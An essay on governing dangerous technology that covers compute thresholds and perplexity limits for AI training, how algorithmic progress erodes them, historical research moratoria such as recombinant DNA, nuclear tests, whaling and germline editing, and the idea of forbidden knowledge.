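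The more serious limitation is that bans on uses depend on a user deciding what the system does, so they offer little protection against an AI system that is dangerous whatever its owner intends. People who fear such systems want to limit what developers may build.

### AI: capping computation

Most proposals of this kind count the arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4, poses systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, more than any model known at the time had used. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends such thresholds as an initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and accepts that some models below the threshold may also be risky.

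*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes turning the filter into a prohibition. Members would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would have to approve and monitor any training between 10²² and 10²⁴. The limit is deliberately low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. Two capable open models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, were trained with about four and five times that much compute. People could keep using existing models.

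A cap on computation limits capability only as long as each operation buys the same amount of capability, and it buys more each year as algorithms and data improve. If the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run at a cap of C can do what would take

C × gᵗ

operations with today's methods. The estimates of g differ widely. *An International Agreement* uses 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives about 6. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites a range that goes up to 60.

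| Yearly gain (g) | Time until a 10²⁴ run matches a 10²⁶ run today | Cap after three years that keeps capability at today's 10²⁴ level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

The times in the middle column also apply to the lower threshold. With a sixfold yearly gain, in 2.6 years a run at 10²² that needs no approval would match a run done today at the prohibited level.

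Small groups of chips become a problem at the same pace. The agreement would let people keep up to 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored data centres. Sixteen of these chips, running at half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After two years of threefold yearly gains, they could get the same result in under three months.

The figure of 60 is probably too high for this purpose. It comes from *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, where a critic replied that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers are widely thought to have used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Even the lower figures may not apply to small runs, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured gain appears only at large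 scale. A cap would also slow the search for better methods, because researchers could no longer try them in large runs. But progress can also be sudden. *An International Agreement* cites an estimate that one invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that the erosion is well advanced. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ as a starting point for regulation in California, and since June it has recommended 10²⁵. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong worried that unmonitored computers may soon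 be enough to train dangerous models. Another pointed out that "most" allows for the strongest Claude models having used more, so the news is less drastic than it first looked.

Lowering a threshold also has a drawback. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs would burden smaller developers and favour richer ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He puts the training compute of the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOPs. If he and McCandlish are both right, companies with comparable models may differ tenfold or more in the compute they use for training, and no single threshold will affect them equally.

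### A different thing to measure

One solution is to measure the model itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on levels of perplexity they won't cross until they have reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Because a better algorithm lowers perplexity directly, nobody has to estimate g.

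Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Models would pass through Pachocki's range in seven weeks at the present rate, rather than eleven months at the earlier one, so there may be little time to prepare.

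Companies could game this number too. Models read text in pieces called tokens. Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. A shared test that measured whole texts would fix that. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give a more contrived example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A company could train an excellent model that never produces the letter Z, and its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would notice this, but there may be subtler tricks.

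Perplexity also measures only the raw model, before the second stage of training, in which developers teach it to solve problems and write code (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that the second stage alone would be enough to turn today's raw models into a superhuman AI researcher. They also expect companies to keep finding better algorithms that the limit forbids them to use. A thief, or a company that broke the agreement, could then advance very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the limit, because a delay is useful even if companies later make up some of it.

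### From a number to a field

Both kinds of limit therefore give their supporters a reason to restrict research. *An International Agreement* would forbid work on more capable general AI, on methods that make training much cheaper, and on anything that would defeat its inspectors. It exempts narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Approved training runs might be limited to a list of permitted methods, so that a new algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research. Inspectors would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers, which seems feasible while only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills.

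The proposal concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that the restriction it proposes might have to cover a fairly broad range of AI research. Barnett thinks governments could not hold AI back for more than a few months without a rule of this kind. He also expects the rule to become much less effective once AI systems can do the research, because interviews with people would reveal less. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, which echoes Joy's point that ideas cannot be put back in the box.

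For AI, Joy's view that narrow limits don't hold is more convincing than Kurzweil's view that they can. A fine-grained cap that leaves research unrestricted would last a few years at most, on the figures above. Solar geoengineering supports Kurzweil's view, because the physical effects of a small experiment stay small.

### What a wide line costs

The benefits lost by restraining a whole field are hard to measure, but genetics allows a rough estimate. In 1974 biologists paused only certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different species, and a year later they resumed under strict guidelines. If governments had closed the whole field, there would have been no insulin from engineered bacteria and far fewer COVID vaccines. Watson and colleagues estimated in *Global Impact of the First Year of COVID-19 Vaccination* (2022) that the vaccines prevented 14.4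 million deaths from the disease in their first year. Manufacturers could still have made the vaccines that contain killed virus, which don't require genetic engineering, but millions more people would have died.

That is a strong argument against closing a field, though not against Joy, who never asked for an end to all genetics. It also assumes that genetics had no part in causing the pandemic. Scientists still dispute whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. If it did, the case for restricting only certain experiments on viruses would be far stronger.

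For AI, most of the benefits at stake are in the future. In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre (2024) argued for an indefinite limit on training computation and said that systems below it could provide nearly all the benefits people really want. He may be right about many everyday uses, but nobody can list what more capable systems would have discovered. *An International Agreement* acknowledges this loss more openly, listing it among the agreement's drawbacks along with harm to industry and some risk of authoritarian abuse.

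It accepts those downsides because many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. With eight billion people alive, an agreement that lowered the chance from 10% to 9% would save 80 million lives on average, more than five times the vaccine figure. This calculation depends on the 10% estimate, which summarizes opinions and is not based on a record of past cases. It also assumes that the agreement would not, as Kurzweil feared, leave the work to people who ignore it.

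## Moratoria, pauses and permanent bans

A moratorium temporarily or provisionally prohibits a specified activity, whereas a ban has no stated end. A pause is usually a short, voluntary moratorium. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson 2016) traces the word "moratorium" to Roman law, under which an emperor could let a debtor pay late. Biologists paused recombinant DNA experiments from July 1974 to February 1975. The pause placed little burden on them, partly because it was short, and the scientists who proposed it had said from the start what would end it.

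Anyone who sets up a moratorium has to decide which activities must stop (its scope), who adopts it and who is bound by it, and which date, event or decision rule will end or loosen it (its exit condition). The people who adopt a moratorium may be the same people it binds, but a group that binds only itself can usually enforce its decision only by persuasion.

| Moratorium | Scope | Who adopted it, and for whom | Exit condition | Outcome |
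|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (1974) | Two kinds of experiment | American biologists, who asked all others to join them | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment | Ended in 1975 with safety rules |
| Commercial whaling (1982) | Commercial catches, but not research or subsistence hunting | The International Whaling Commission, for members that did not object | A review by 1990, then a three-quarters vote | Never lifted |
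| Radioactive waste at sea (1983) | All dumping | Members of a treaty on ocean dumping, for themselves | An expert assessment due in 1985 | Became a ban in 1993 |
| Antarctic mining (1991) | All mineral activity except science | Antarctic Treaty members, for themselves | A review conference, possible from 2048 | In force |
| American nuclear tests (1992) | All American test explosions | Congress, for the US government | July 1993 at the earliest; later, a test ban treaty taking effect | The treaty has not taken effect |
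| Genetically modified crops (1999) | New approvals | Twelve governments, for the whole European Union | Stricter rules on risk, labelling and tracing | Approvals resumed in 2004 |

Herzog and Parson studied twelve moratoria, including these six, and sorted them by purpose. A risk-management moratorium gives people time to study a danger and learn to control it. A bargaining moratorium stops acts that could wreck a negotiation. A principled-conflict moratorium is a partial victory for people who think the activity is wrong in itself. Slightly fewer than half of the twelve mix these purposes.

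### Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 2025

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory about an experiment she and Berg were planning. They meant to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and put the result into bacteria. Robert Pollack, one of the instructors, feared that the bacteria might spread harmful genes and telephoned Berg to talk him out of the experiment. Berg dropped it, according to *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper by Cook-Deegan for an American bioethics commission.

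One laboratory's restraint was soon not enough. In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen found a fairly easy way to splice genes into bacteria, and many others wanted to use it. Scientists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee, which Berg then chaired. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists throughout the world to join its members in "voluntarily deferring" two kinds of experiment:

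- giving bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or for toxins that they don't naturally carry
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria

The letter also asked scientists to think carefully before putting any other animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop. The deferral was to last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to keep the new molecules from spreading. The committee called an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines, so work towards the exit condition began at once.

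Some researchers thought the hazards were exaggerated, but no one is known to have broken the moratorium. Many researchers were afraid of an accident. They also had reason to fear that outsiders would impose clumsier rules if scientists did nothing.

About 150 people, including 16 reporters, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each class with safety measures, many taken from laboratories that already handled dangerous germs. They decided to resume the deferred work under these measures, though a minority protested. They kept the moratorium only for DNA from highly dangerous organisms and for some experiments with more than ten litres of culture.

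An NIH committee adopted the Asilomar draft as its interim rules on the day the meeting ended, and NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments, and often also required the use of weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. NIH chose not to turn the guidelines into regulations so that it could change them quickly. Most private companies followed them anyway, partly to avoid legislation. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on the subject in a few years, but none became law.

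Following the guidelines did not always make the work safer. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher in San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier molecule that NIH had approved but not yet certified. He destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier, which, according to Cook-Deegan, was technically worse and less safe. NIH certified the original carrier that July.

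NIH began revising the guidelines within months of issuing them, as evidence mounted that the risks were smaller than people had feared. By the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. Herzog and Parson report that millions of recombinant DNA experiments have caused no hazardous incident. This doesn't show that the moratorium was a mistake, because nobody could have known the result in 1974 and the moratorium delayed a few kinds of work by only seven months.

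In February 2025 some 300 people met at Asilomar to reconsider the work of the 1975 meeting there. The organisers in 1975 had concentrated on accidents and left aside biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. That now looks like a serious omission, since the Soviet Union was setting up its secret biological weapons programme at about the same time. The 2025 meeting took up weapons, artificial cells, the use of AI in biology and the release of engineered organisms outside laboratories. Groups of participants issued separate appeals rather than a single set of rules like that of 1975, which suggests how much harder it has become for biologists to agree on what should stop.

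### When a pause buys useful time

A risk-management moratorium works only if it covers the dangerous activity but leaves people free to study the danger. This was easy with recombinant DNA, because scientists could develop containment without doing the experiments they were worried about. The condition for lifting the moratorium also has to be strict enough that outsiders trust the decision to resume.

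In 2011 two laboratories announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass between mammals. In January 2012, 39 researchers agreed to stop such work for sixty days, partly to explain its benefits to the public. They later extended the moratorium indefinitely, then ended it in early 2013, before anyone had completed the risk assessment that NIH had called for. One critic wrote in *Nature* that the researchers had spent the time on "an academic exercise of self-justification". After several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for such work in 2014.

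The biologists of 1974 were also protecting their own interests, and they too excluded most outsiders from the decision. But they used the pause to write rules that restricted their own research.

### Nuclear tests

A bargaining moratorium has to stop whatever each side is tempted to do during the talks, be fair enough for everyone to comply, and last until they can agree. The United States and Mexico did this in the Gulf of Mexico. American companies could drill in very deep water and Mexico's state oil company could not, so Mexico feared that the American companies would drain shared oil fields from their side. In 2000 the two governments agreed not to drill within 1.4 nautical miles of their new boundary for ten years, and they later extended the moratorium. They used the time to negotiate rules for sharing the oil, and American leasing near the boundary began in 2014.

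The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, when they began to negotiate a test ban. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, and it set off more than fifty explosions in just over two months, including Tsar Bomba. It must have prepared many of them during the moratorium. Simon Cleobury, in a 2024 paper for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that moratoria have this weakness in general, because a test is obvious but a country can prepare for one in secret, and a moratorium seldom comes with inspectors.

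Herzog and Parson think the 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing helped bring about the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 by showing that stopping tests was practical. They may be right, but the treaty came two years after the moratorium collapsed, and it allowed the underground tests that the moratorium had stopped.

The nuclear test moratoria of the 1990s were much more successful. The Soviet Union announced one in 1991 and France followed in 1992. Congress then stopped American tests until at least July 1993, and President Clinton extended the halt until a comprehensive test ban treaty could take effect. Governments adopted that treaty in 1996, but it requires ratification by 44 named countries, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The treaty has therefore never taken effect, and an American halt first set for less than a year has lasted for decades.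 France resumed testing in 1995, met worldwide protests, and stopped again within months.

Cleobury concludes that a moratorium gains value the longer countries keep to it, because breaking it becomes politically more damaging. The moratoria on nuclear testing support this conclusion, but they are still only promises. Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2023. In October 2025 President Trump said that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary said a few days later that these would not involve nuclear explosions.

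Voluntary moratoria have not led to a treaty against making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. France, Russia, Britain and the United States have each said they no longer do so, but this is a small sacrifice for countries that already have large stocks, and it has not persuaded China or Pakistan to negotiate.

### Whales and modified crops

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which had set catch limits since the 1940s, voted 25 to 7 to reduce all commercial limits to zero from 1986. It was supposed to review the decision by 1990 on the advice of its scientists. The scientists concluded that hunters could safely take whales from some populations. Most governments still refused to lift the moratorium until there were new procedures to enforce the limits, and the chairman of the scientific committee resigned. Norway continued whaling under a formal objection, and Japan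 under the exemption for research. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

The European moratorium on genetically modified crops also appeared to be a pause until more scientific evidence was available. In 1999 twelve governments, enough to block any new approval, said they would suspend approvals until the EU had stricter rules. The EU officially denied that there had ever been a moratorium, but it adopted the rules, and approvals slowly resumed in 2004.

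In *Moratoria in international politics*, Lieberman, Gray and Groom (2011) compared the EU's crop moratorium with the whaling moratorium. They found that both formally postponed a decision until scientists had done more research, but neither worked that way in practice. The crop moratorium cooled a political quarrel while the EU was under pressure from its own members over the environment and from the United States over trade. The whaling moratorium was a moral condemnation of killing whales.

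This explains why the scientists' 1990 report changed so little. Someone who thinks killing whales is wrong has no reason to change their mind on learning that the species will survive. Herzog and Parson class whaling as a mixed case, since some governments did worry about extinction. They argue that opponents who want a ban but lack the votes have to recruit people with other concerns. The result is often a moratorium with a scientific review that the strongest opponents never expected to settle anything.

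For those opponents, a principled-conflict moratorium works if it holds until political opinion shifts in their favour. This happened with the dumping of radioactive waste at sea, which Greenpeace campaigned against. In 1983 governments adopted a voluntary moratorium pending an expert assessment. The experts reached no conclusion in 1985. After six years, a second panel found no significant harm but stressed the importance of protecting the sea, so both sides could quote it. By then most governments opposed dumping. British seafarers had refused to handle the waste, and Japan, which had once wanted to resume dumping, now supported a ban. Governments adopted one in 1993.

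Herzog and Parson suggest that the moratorium on genetically modified crops may have worn out both sides until they were willing to compromise. Vandalism of field trials declined, and in 2015 the EU began letting each country ban the growing of a modified crop that the EU had approved.

### "A ban I don't want to call a ban"

Cook-Deegan accepts that some moratoria, including the one on recombinant DNA, are suspensions while people work something out. In other cases, he writes, "moratorium" means "a ban I don't want to call a ban", and the suggestion that it will soon end is deliberately dishonest.

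His main example is American policy on research with human embryos and fetuses, the only pure case of principled conflict that Herzog and Parson found. In 1975 federal rules allowed the government to fund research on in vitro fertilization if an ethics board approved it. The board lost its budget in 1980 and nobody replaced it, so no project could get approval. This was a de facto moratorium, a suspension caused by inaction rather than a declared decision. Congress later wrote prohibitions into law. Since 1996 it has attached one to the yearly health spending bill, so the prohibition is formally temporary, but Congress keeps renewing it. Cook-Deegan judged that it was plainly meant to be permanent.

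Judging a moratorium by its supporters' intentions is difficult when they have different ones. The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, provides an unusually clear record of this. Its members considered two uses of cloned human embryos. One was to produce children, and the other was medical research, in which scientists would take stem cells from the embryo and destroy it. The members' own preferences, as the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002) records them, were:

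| Use of cloning | Permit now, with regulation | Moratorium | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| To produce children | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| For medical research | 7 | 3 | 7 |

The council recommended a four-year moratorium on research by ten votes to seven, although only three members thought a moratorium was the best policy. The other seven votes in favor appear to have come from the members who wanted a ban. If so, most of the moratorium's supporters would have preferred to make it permanent.

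Their proposal was still a moratorium rather than a disguised ban, because it would have lapsed after four years unless opponents of the research won a new vote in Congress. The whaling moratorium, by contrast, continues unless supporters of whaling win a three-quarters vote. The best way to tell a moratorium from a ban is to check whether it ends if nobody acts. This test works less well for restrictions in the yearly spending bill, which expire each year but are easy to renew, since Congress has to pass such a bill anyway and can repeat last year's wording.

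The council's majority argued that four years would let scientists use animal studies to learn whether the research was needed, and would give supporters of the research a reason to help design regulations. The minority replied that animal experiments could not reveal enough about human diseases, so only the research itself could show its value. The scope problem arises here too, because the moratorium would have stopped part of the study it was meant to allow time for. Congress enacted neither proposal. A moratorium that began in 2002 would have ended in 2006, when Japanese researchers reported making similar stem cells from ordinary mouse cells, without embryos. The majority's hope for another method was therefore reasonable, although the new method did not depend on stopping the old one.

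### Changing genes that children inherit

A change to the DNA of sperm, eggs or early embryos can pass to every later generation. In the 1980s no one could make such changes safely in people, and governments held back in very different ways. Germany made such changes a crime in 1990. In the United States, an advocacy group urged the NIH committee on recombinant DNA to ban them in 1985. The committee replied that it "will not at present entertain" proposals for them. Britain set up an authority to license embryo research, but the law did not let it license genetic changes.

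Cook-Deegan preferred the American wording and used mitochondrial disease to show why. Mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy, have a few genes of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers. Some women carry faulty ones that cause severe disease. In 1995 researchers proposed moving the nucleus of such a woman's egg into another woman's egg that had healthy mitochondria. A daughter born this way would pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children, so the change is heritable, although nobody has edited a gene. The procedure was very likely a crime in Germany, where parliament would have had to change the law to permit it, whereas the American committee could have announced a new policy.

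Britain's parliament legalised mitochondrial donation in 2015, and in July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported that eight children had been born using the technique. In the United States, a committee's soft wording had left the option open, but since the end of 2015 Congress has used its spending bills to stop the drug regulator from considering applications to use the technique.

CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise way to cut DNA at a chosen place, made the question urgent. In *Why Avoid the “M-Word” in Human Genome Editing?* (The Hastings Center), Françoise Baylis traces the wording of the debate. An international summit in 2015 declared that clinical use would be irresponsible "unless and until" it was safe and had broad agreement in society. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies loosened these requirements without announcing the change. It wrote that trials could begin if certain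 conditions were met, and broad agreement was no longer clearly one of them.

In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, who had already been born. Four months later, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Baylis and two of the pioneers of CRISPR, called for a global moratorium on making genetically modified children. They suggested that it last perhaps five years, after which a country could allow a particular use if it first gave public notice and consulted other countries. They exempted laboratory research on embryos that nobody would implant.

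David Baltimore, who had chaired both summits held by then, said the organisers had consciously avoided the word "moratorium" because people associate it with "very firm rules". He had signed the 1974 letter himself. Baylis counts four signatories of the 2015 statement who joined the call for a moratorium, and four others, including Baltimore, who supported a temporary prohibition but objected to calling it a moratorium. The dispute was partly about the word, but flexible wording also creates a practical problem, because if nobody has agreed on what must happen before trials begin, one committee can decide that enough has happened.

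In May 2025 three organisations from the gene therapy field called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing. Their members mostly treat patients by changing cells that are not passed on to children, and a scandal over edited babies could damage that work. Like the biologists of 1974, they want to protect the rest of their field. But they need to restrain outsiders, who are less likely to listen. Later that year an American company called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing.

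### Ways out

Of the conditions for ending a moratorium, a fixed term is the easiest to check. But the date may arrive before anyone understands the risk, and companies that expect the moratorium to end can use the last year to prepare.

Tying the exit to an event avoids this, but the event may never come, as with the test ban treaty. People may also be able to cause or prevent the event. Finke considers relaxing limits on AI after a period without serious AI incidents, and notes that anyone who wanted to keep the limits could stage an incident.

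Expert judgment worked well for ending the recombinant DNA moratorium because most of the people who had to accept it respected the experts. The panels on radioactive waste did not have the same respect. A moratorium that depends on experts also needs someone to appoint and pay them, as the American ethics board showed.

When a moratorium can be ended by a vote, the result may depend on the size of the majority required. A simple majority can end it soon after opinion shifts, while a three-quarters rule lets a minority keep it in place for decades.

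A withdrawal clause lets one country leave a moratorium while the rest continue. The United States insisted on one for the Antarctic mining moratorium. If new mining rules have not taken effect within three years of a review conference, any member may give notice and start mining two years later. The delay gives the others time to negotiate, but they cannot keep a determined country in the moratorium forever.

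Finke examined how earlier treaties, including those on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, provide for withdrawal or termination, to see how an agreement to limit AI might end. None of them includes criteria for ending the whole treaty once its purpose has been achieved. Most of their exit terms cover how a single country may leave, and some treaties also have an expiry date. The lack of such criteria is less surprising for biological weapons, which governments never meant to permit again, than it would be for AI, since most proposals expect development to resume once it is safe.

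Defining "safe" is difficult. Finke compares possible conditions for ending a pause by how accurately they track the risk and how easily governments could verify them. A fixed term is easy to verify but tracks the risk poorly. Progress in safety research tracks it best, but nobody has yet defined how much would be enough. He therefore proposes five-year limits on the computing power used for training. While they applied, a new organisation would draft the conditions for relaxing them. If governments couldn't agree on the draft, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end.

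With algorithms improving three- to sixfold a year, a training run at the compute cap after five years would match one using 243 to almost 7,800 times as much compute at the start. Unless governments lowered the cap in the meantime, the moratorium would lose much of its effect before they met to decide on its future.

Finke would also let a member withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest large data centre so far took around four months to build, so a longer notice period might hold members back while the outsider overtook them. If there were no such outsider, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

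This reasoning applies better to an honest member than to a dishonest one. A government that wanted to break out could cite an extraordinary event of its own choosing. If it already had the data centres, it could start a huge training run on the day the notice expired. The other members would have had four months' warning, but they might only be able to respond by racing too.

### Getting stuck

Just Security's *Why a Global “Moratorium” on Solar Radiation Management Deployment* argues against moratoria in general, as well as one on solar geoengineering. It argues that moratoria are hard to lift because people come to treat them as stricter than their wording, and because those who agreed to stop may never agree on what would justify starting again. Its main historical example is whaling. It adds that the word “moratorium” suggests that an activity is undesirable, which may discourage scientists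 and funders from work that is still allowed.

A fair amount of evidence supports the first point. By 2016, only three of the twelve moratoria Herzog and Parson studied had clearly ended with the activity resuming: those on recombinant DNA, crop approvals and drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. The one on dumping had become a ban, and most of the others continued in some form. But Herzog and Parson chose cases that had attracted wide debate and a scholarly literature, so they would have missed short moratoria that ended quietly. Some of the long moratoria, such as the freeze on territorial claims in Antarctica, also lasted because governments were content with them.

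A moratorium on the most alarming use of a technology can protect research on its other uses, as the debate over human cloning suggests. After Scottish scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997, the American biotechnology industry and several scientific societies promised not to clone people. A Senate bill the next year would have made it a crime to create any cloned human embryo, even for research. Drug companies and medical organisations argued that the voluntary moratoria and the drug regulator's powers were enough protection. The bill's opponents blocked it, and research on cloned cells continued.

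The scientists gave up human cloning easily because hardly any of them wanted to do it. They also limited the moratorium to the birth of a cloned child, so nobody could mistake laboratory work for a violation. A moratorium protects researchers less when the permitted experiment is a smaller version of the forbidden act, because critics can say the forbidden act has already begun.

Just Security would prefer governments and research funders to declare individually that using the technology is premature. They could do this immediately, without a long negotiation, and could express support for research in the same statement. But such a declaration is also a provisional prohibition, and it has no exit condition, so each government would decide for itself when to lift it.

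## Restraint on knowledge and restraint on artifacts

Knowledge is harder to control than physical things such as oil. Inspectors can count missiles and watch workers cut them up, but nobody can count the people who have understood a published paper or make them forget it. Some people therefore want to stop dangerous knowledge before anyone has it, for example with a moratorium on an experiment. How much that achieves depends on how far one can separate the research from the artifact it makes possible.

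### Four objections under one name

People call knowledge "forbidden" when they think it too dangerous or too wrong to seek, publish or possess. The idea comes from the story of Adam and Eve, and the philosopher Deborah Johnson remarks in *Forbidden Knowledge and Science as Professional Activity* (1996) that its meaning for modern science is not so obvious. A committee that forbids an experiment has to guess what the experiment would lead to, whereas God in the story knows what the fruit will do.

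Roger Shattuck, a literary scholar, traced the idea of forbidden knowledge through Faust and Frankenstein to the atomic bomb in his 1996 book of that name. He ended with six kinds, including knowledge beyond human reach, knowledge that some authority prohibits, and knowledge that is dangerous or unwelcome. For sorting cases of restraint, asking what people object to is more useful than these categories.

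| Objection to | Example | What would meet the objection |
|---|---|---|
| The method | The Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left black men with syphilis untreated | Answering the question in an acceptable way |
| The finding | A cheap and easy way to enrich uranium | Not looking for it |
| The publication | Details that would help someone make a virus more dangerous | Keeping the details from people who might misuse them |
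| Knowing it at all | Secrets that belong to God, in some religious traditions | Staying ignorant |

*The production of forbidden knowledge* notes that scholars usually recognise only two types of forbidden knowledge, one forbidden for unacceptable methods and the other for dangerous consequences. But dangerous findings and dangerous publications call for restraint at different times. If a finding is dangerous even when kept secret, because it will leak or because its owner may use it, people have to refrain from the research. If only spreading it is dangerous, they can do the research and withhold the details.

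The objection to knowing something at all doesn't depend on consequences, so evidence about risks can't answer it. It is also hard to distinguish from other motives for restraint. The bioethicist Leon Kass (1995) wrote that even the founders of modern science censored themselves, partly to escape persecution and partly to protect people whom their truths might harm. Descartes withheld his book *The World* after he heard of Galileo's punishment, apparently out of fear.

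### The case for free inquiry

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the best-known defence of open discussion. *Two Millian Arguments* (Eigi 2012) summarises it in three points. A popular opinion may be false, and rival opinions help people discover this. If the popular opinion is true, people understand it better when they have to defend it. Most opinions are only partly true, so rival opinions can supply the missing part.

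Mistaken restraints are especially hard to correct in science. If a government forbids an experiment because it wrongly thinks the result would be dangerous, the experiment may be the only way to discover the mistake. NIH could relax its rules on recombinant DNA because researchers had gone on working and nothing terrible had happened.

Nobody can predict the benefits of research very well either. In 1889 two German scientists studying digestion removed a dog's pancreas, and the dog unexpectedly developed diabetes, which led to the discovery of insulin. In the 1960s biologists studied how bacteria cut up the DNA of invading viruses, which provided the tools to make human insulin in bacteria. A committee that wanted to help diabetics would have had little reason to choose either project.

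The dangers are just as hard to foresee. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to control pests by making mice infertile reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. A rule against research with dangerous aims would not have stopped them. And research that looks dangerous may produce a vaccine that people need when a similar threat arises in nature.

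Censors also restrain knowledge. The Soviet Union suppressed genetics for years in favour of Trofim Lysenko's false theories. Even the biologist Robert Sinsheimer, who wanted some limits on research, conceded in *The Presumptions of Science* (1978) that constraint on science had so far been the work of "bigots and charlatans". Democracies have milder versions of this problem. In 2003 some members of the US Congress attacked a list of NIH grants, many of them for research on sexuality, and it emerged that a conservative lobby group had drawn it up.

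Laws against research also have practical faults:

- **Researchers can move.** Some scientists who worked on embryonic stem cells left for countries with friendlier laws. A worldwide ban would prevent this, but governments rarely agree on one. Every government that stated a view at the United Nations wanted to ban cloning to produce children, and the attempt still failed because they disagreed about cloning for medical research.
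- **Legislators draft badly.** After Dolly the sheep, lawmakers in at least 26 US states proposed bans on human cloning, with at least 14 definitions of it. Bills in five states seemed to make identical twins illegal. In 2004 a Californian county passed a ban on modified crops that defined DNA as a protein.
- **Laws outlast the science behind them.** In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists soon found that perhaps half of all chemicals do so at very high doses, but Congress did not change the law until 1996.

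These faults are strong objections to a criminal ban on a whole line of research. They are weaker objections to a funder's rule, which officials can rewrite in months, or to limits on work that needs a large, visible plant. Bad drafting and outdated laws also affect the regulation of artifacts, as the missile and computing thresholds show. Of the objections, the unpredictability of results is the most specific to restraint on knowledge.

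### When a finding amounts to instructions

In *Unacceptable Images*, the first chapter of *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Philip Kitcher imagines research showing that the right mixture of broccoli, bananas and bluefish would explode with more force than the Hiroshima bomb. He thinks that even firm believers in free inquiry might accept a duty to stop such work. Governments can restrict access to uranium but could hardly do the same for common foods, so the last chance to prevent disaster would come before the discovery.

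Sinsheimer preferred to call such knowledge "inopportune". He compared a society to an embryo, which has to express its genes in the right order, and asked whether a society might also need to acquire its knowledge in a measured order to avoid disaster. One of his examples was research on easier ways to separate isotopes, which could make bomb material cheap. In the same 1978 issue of the journal *Daedalus*, on the limits of inquiry, the biologist David Baltimore argued that nobody could devise controls to cut off an area of fundamental research. Both arguments have some merit, because regulators could define isotope separation fairly precisely but could not tell which experiments to stop under a rule against whatever might upset society.

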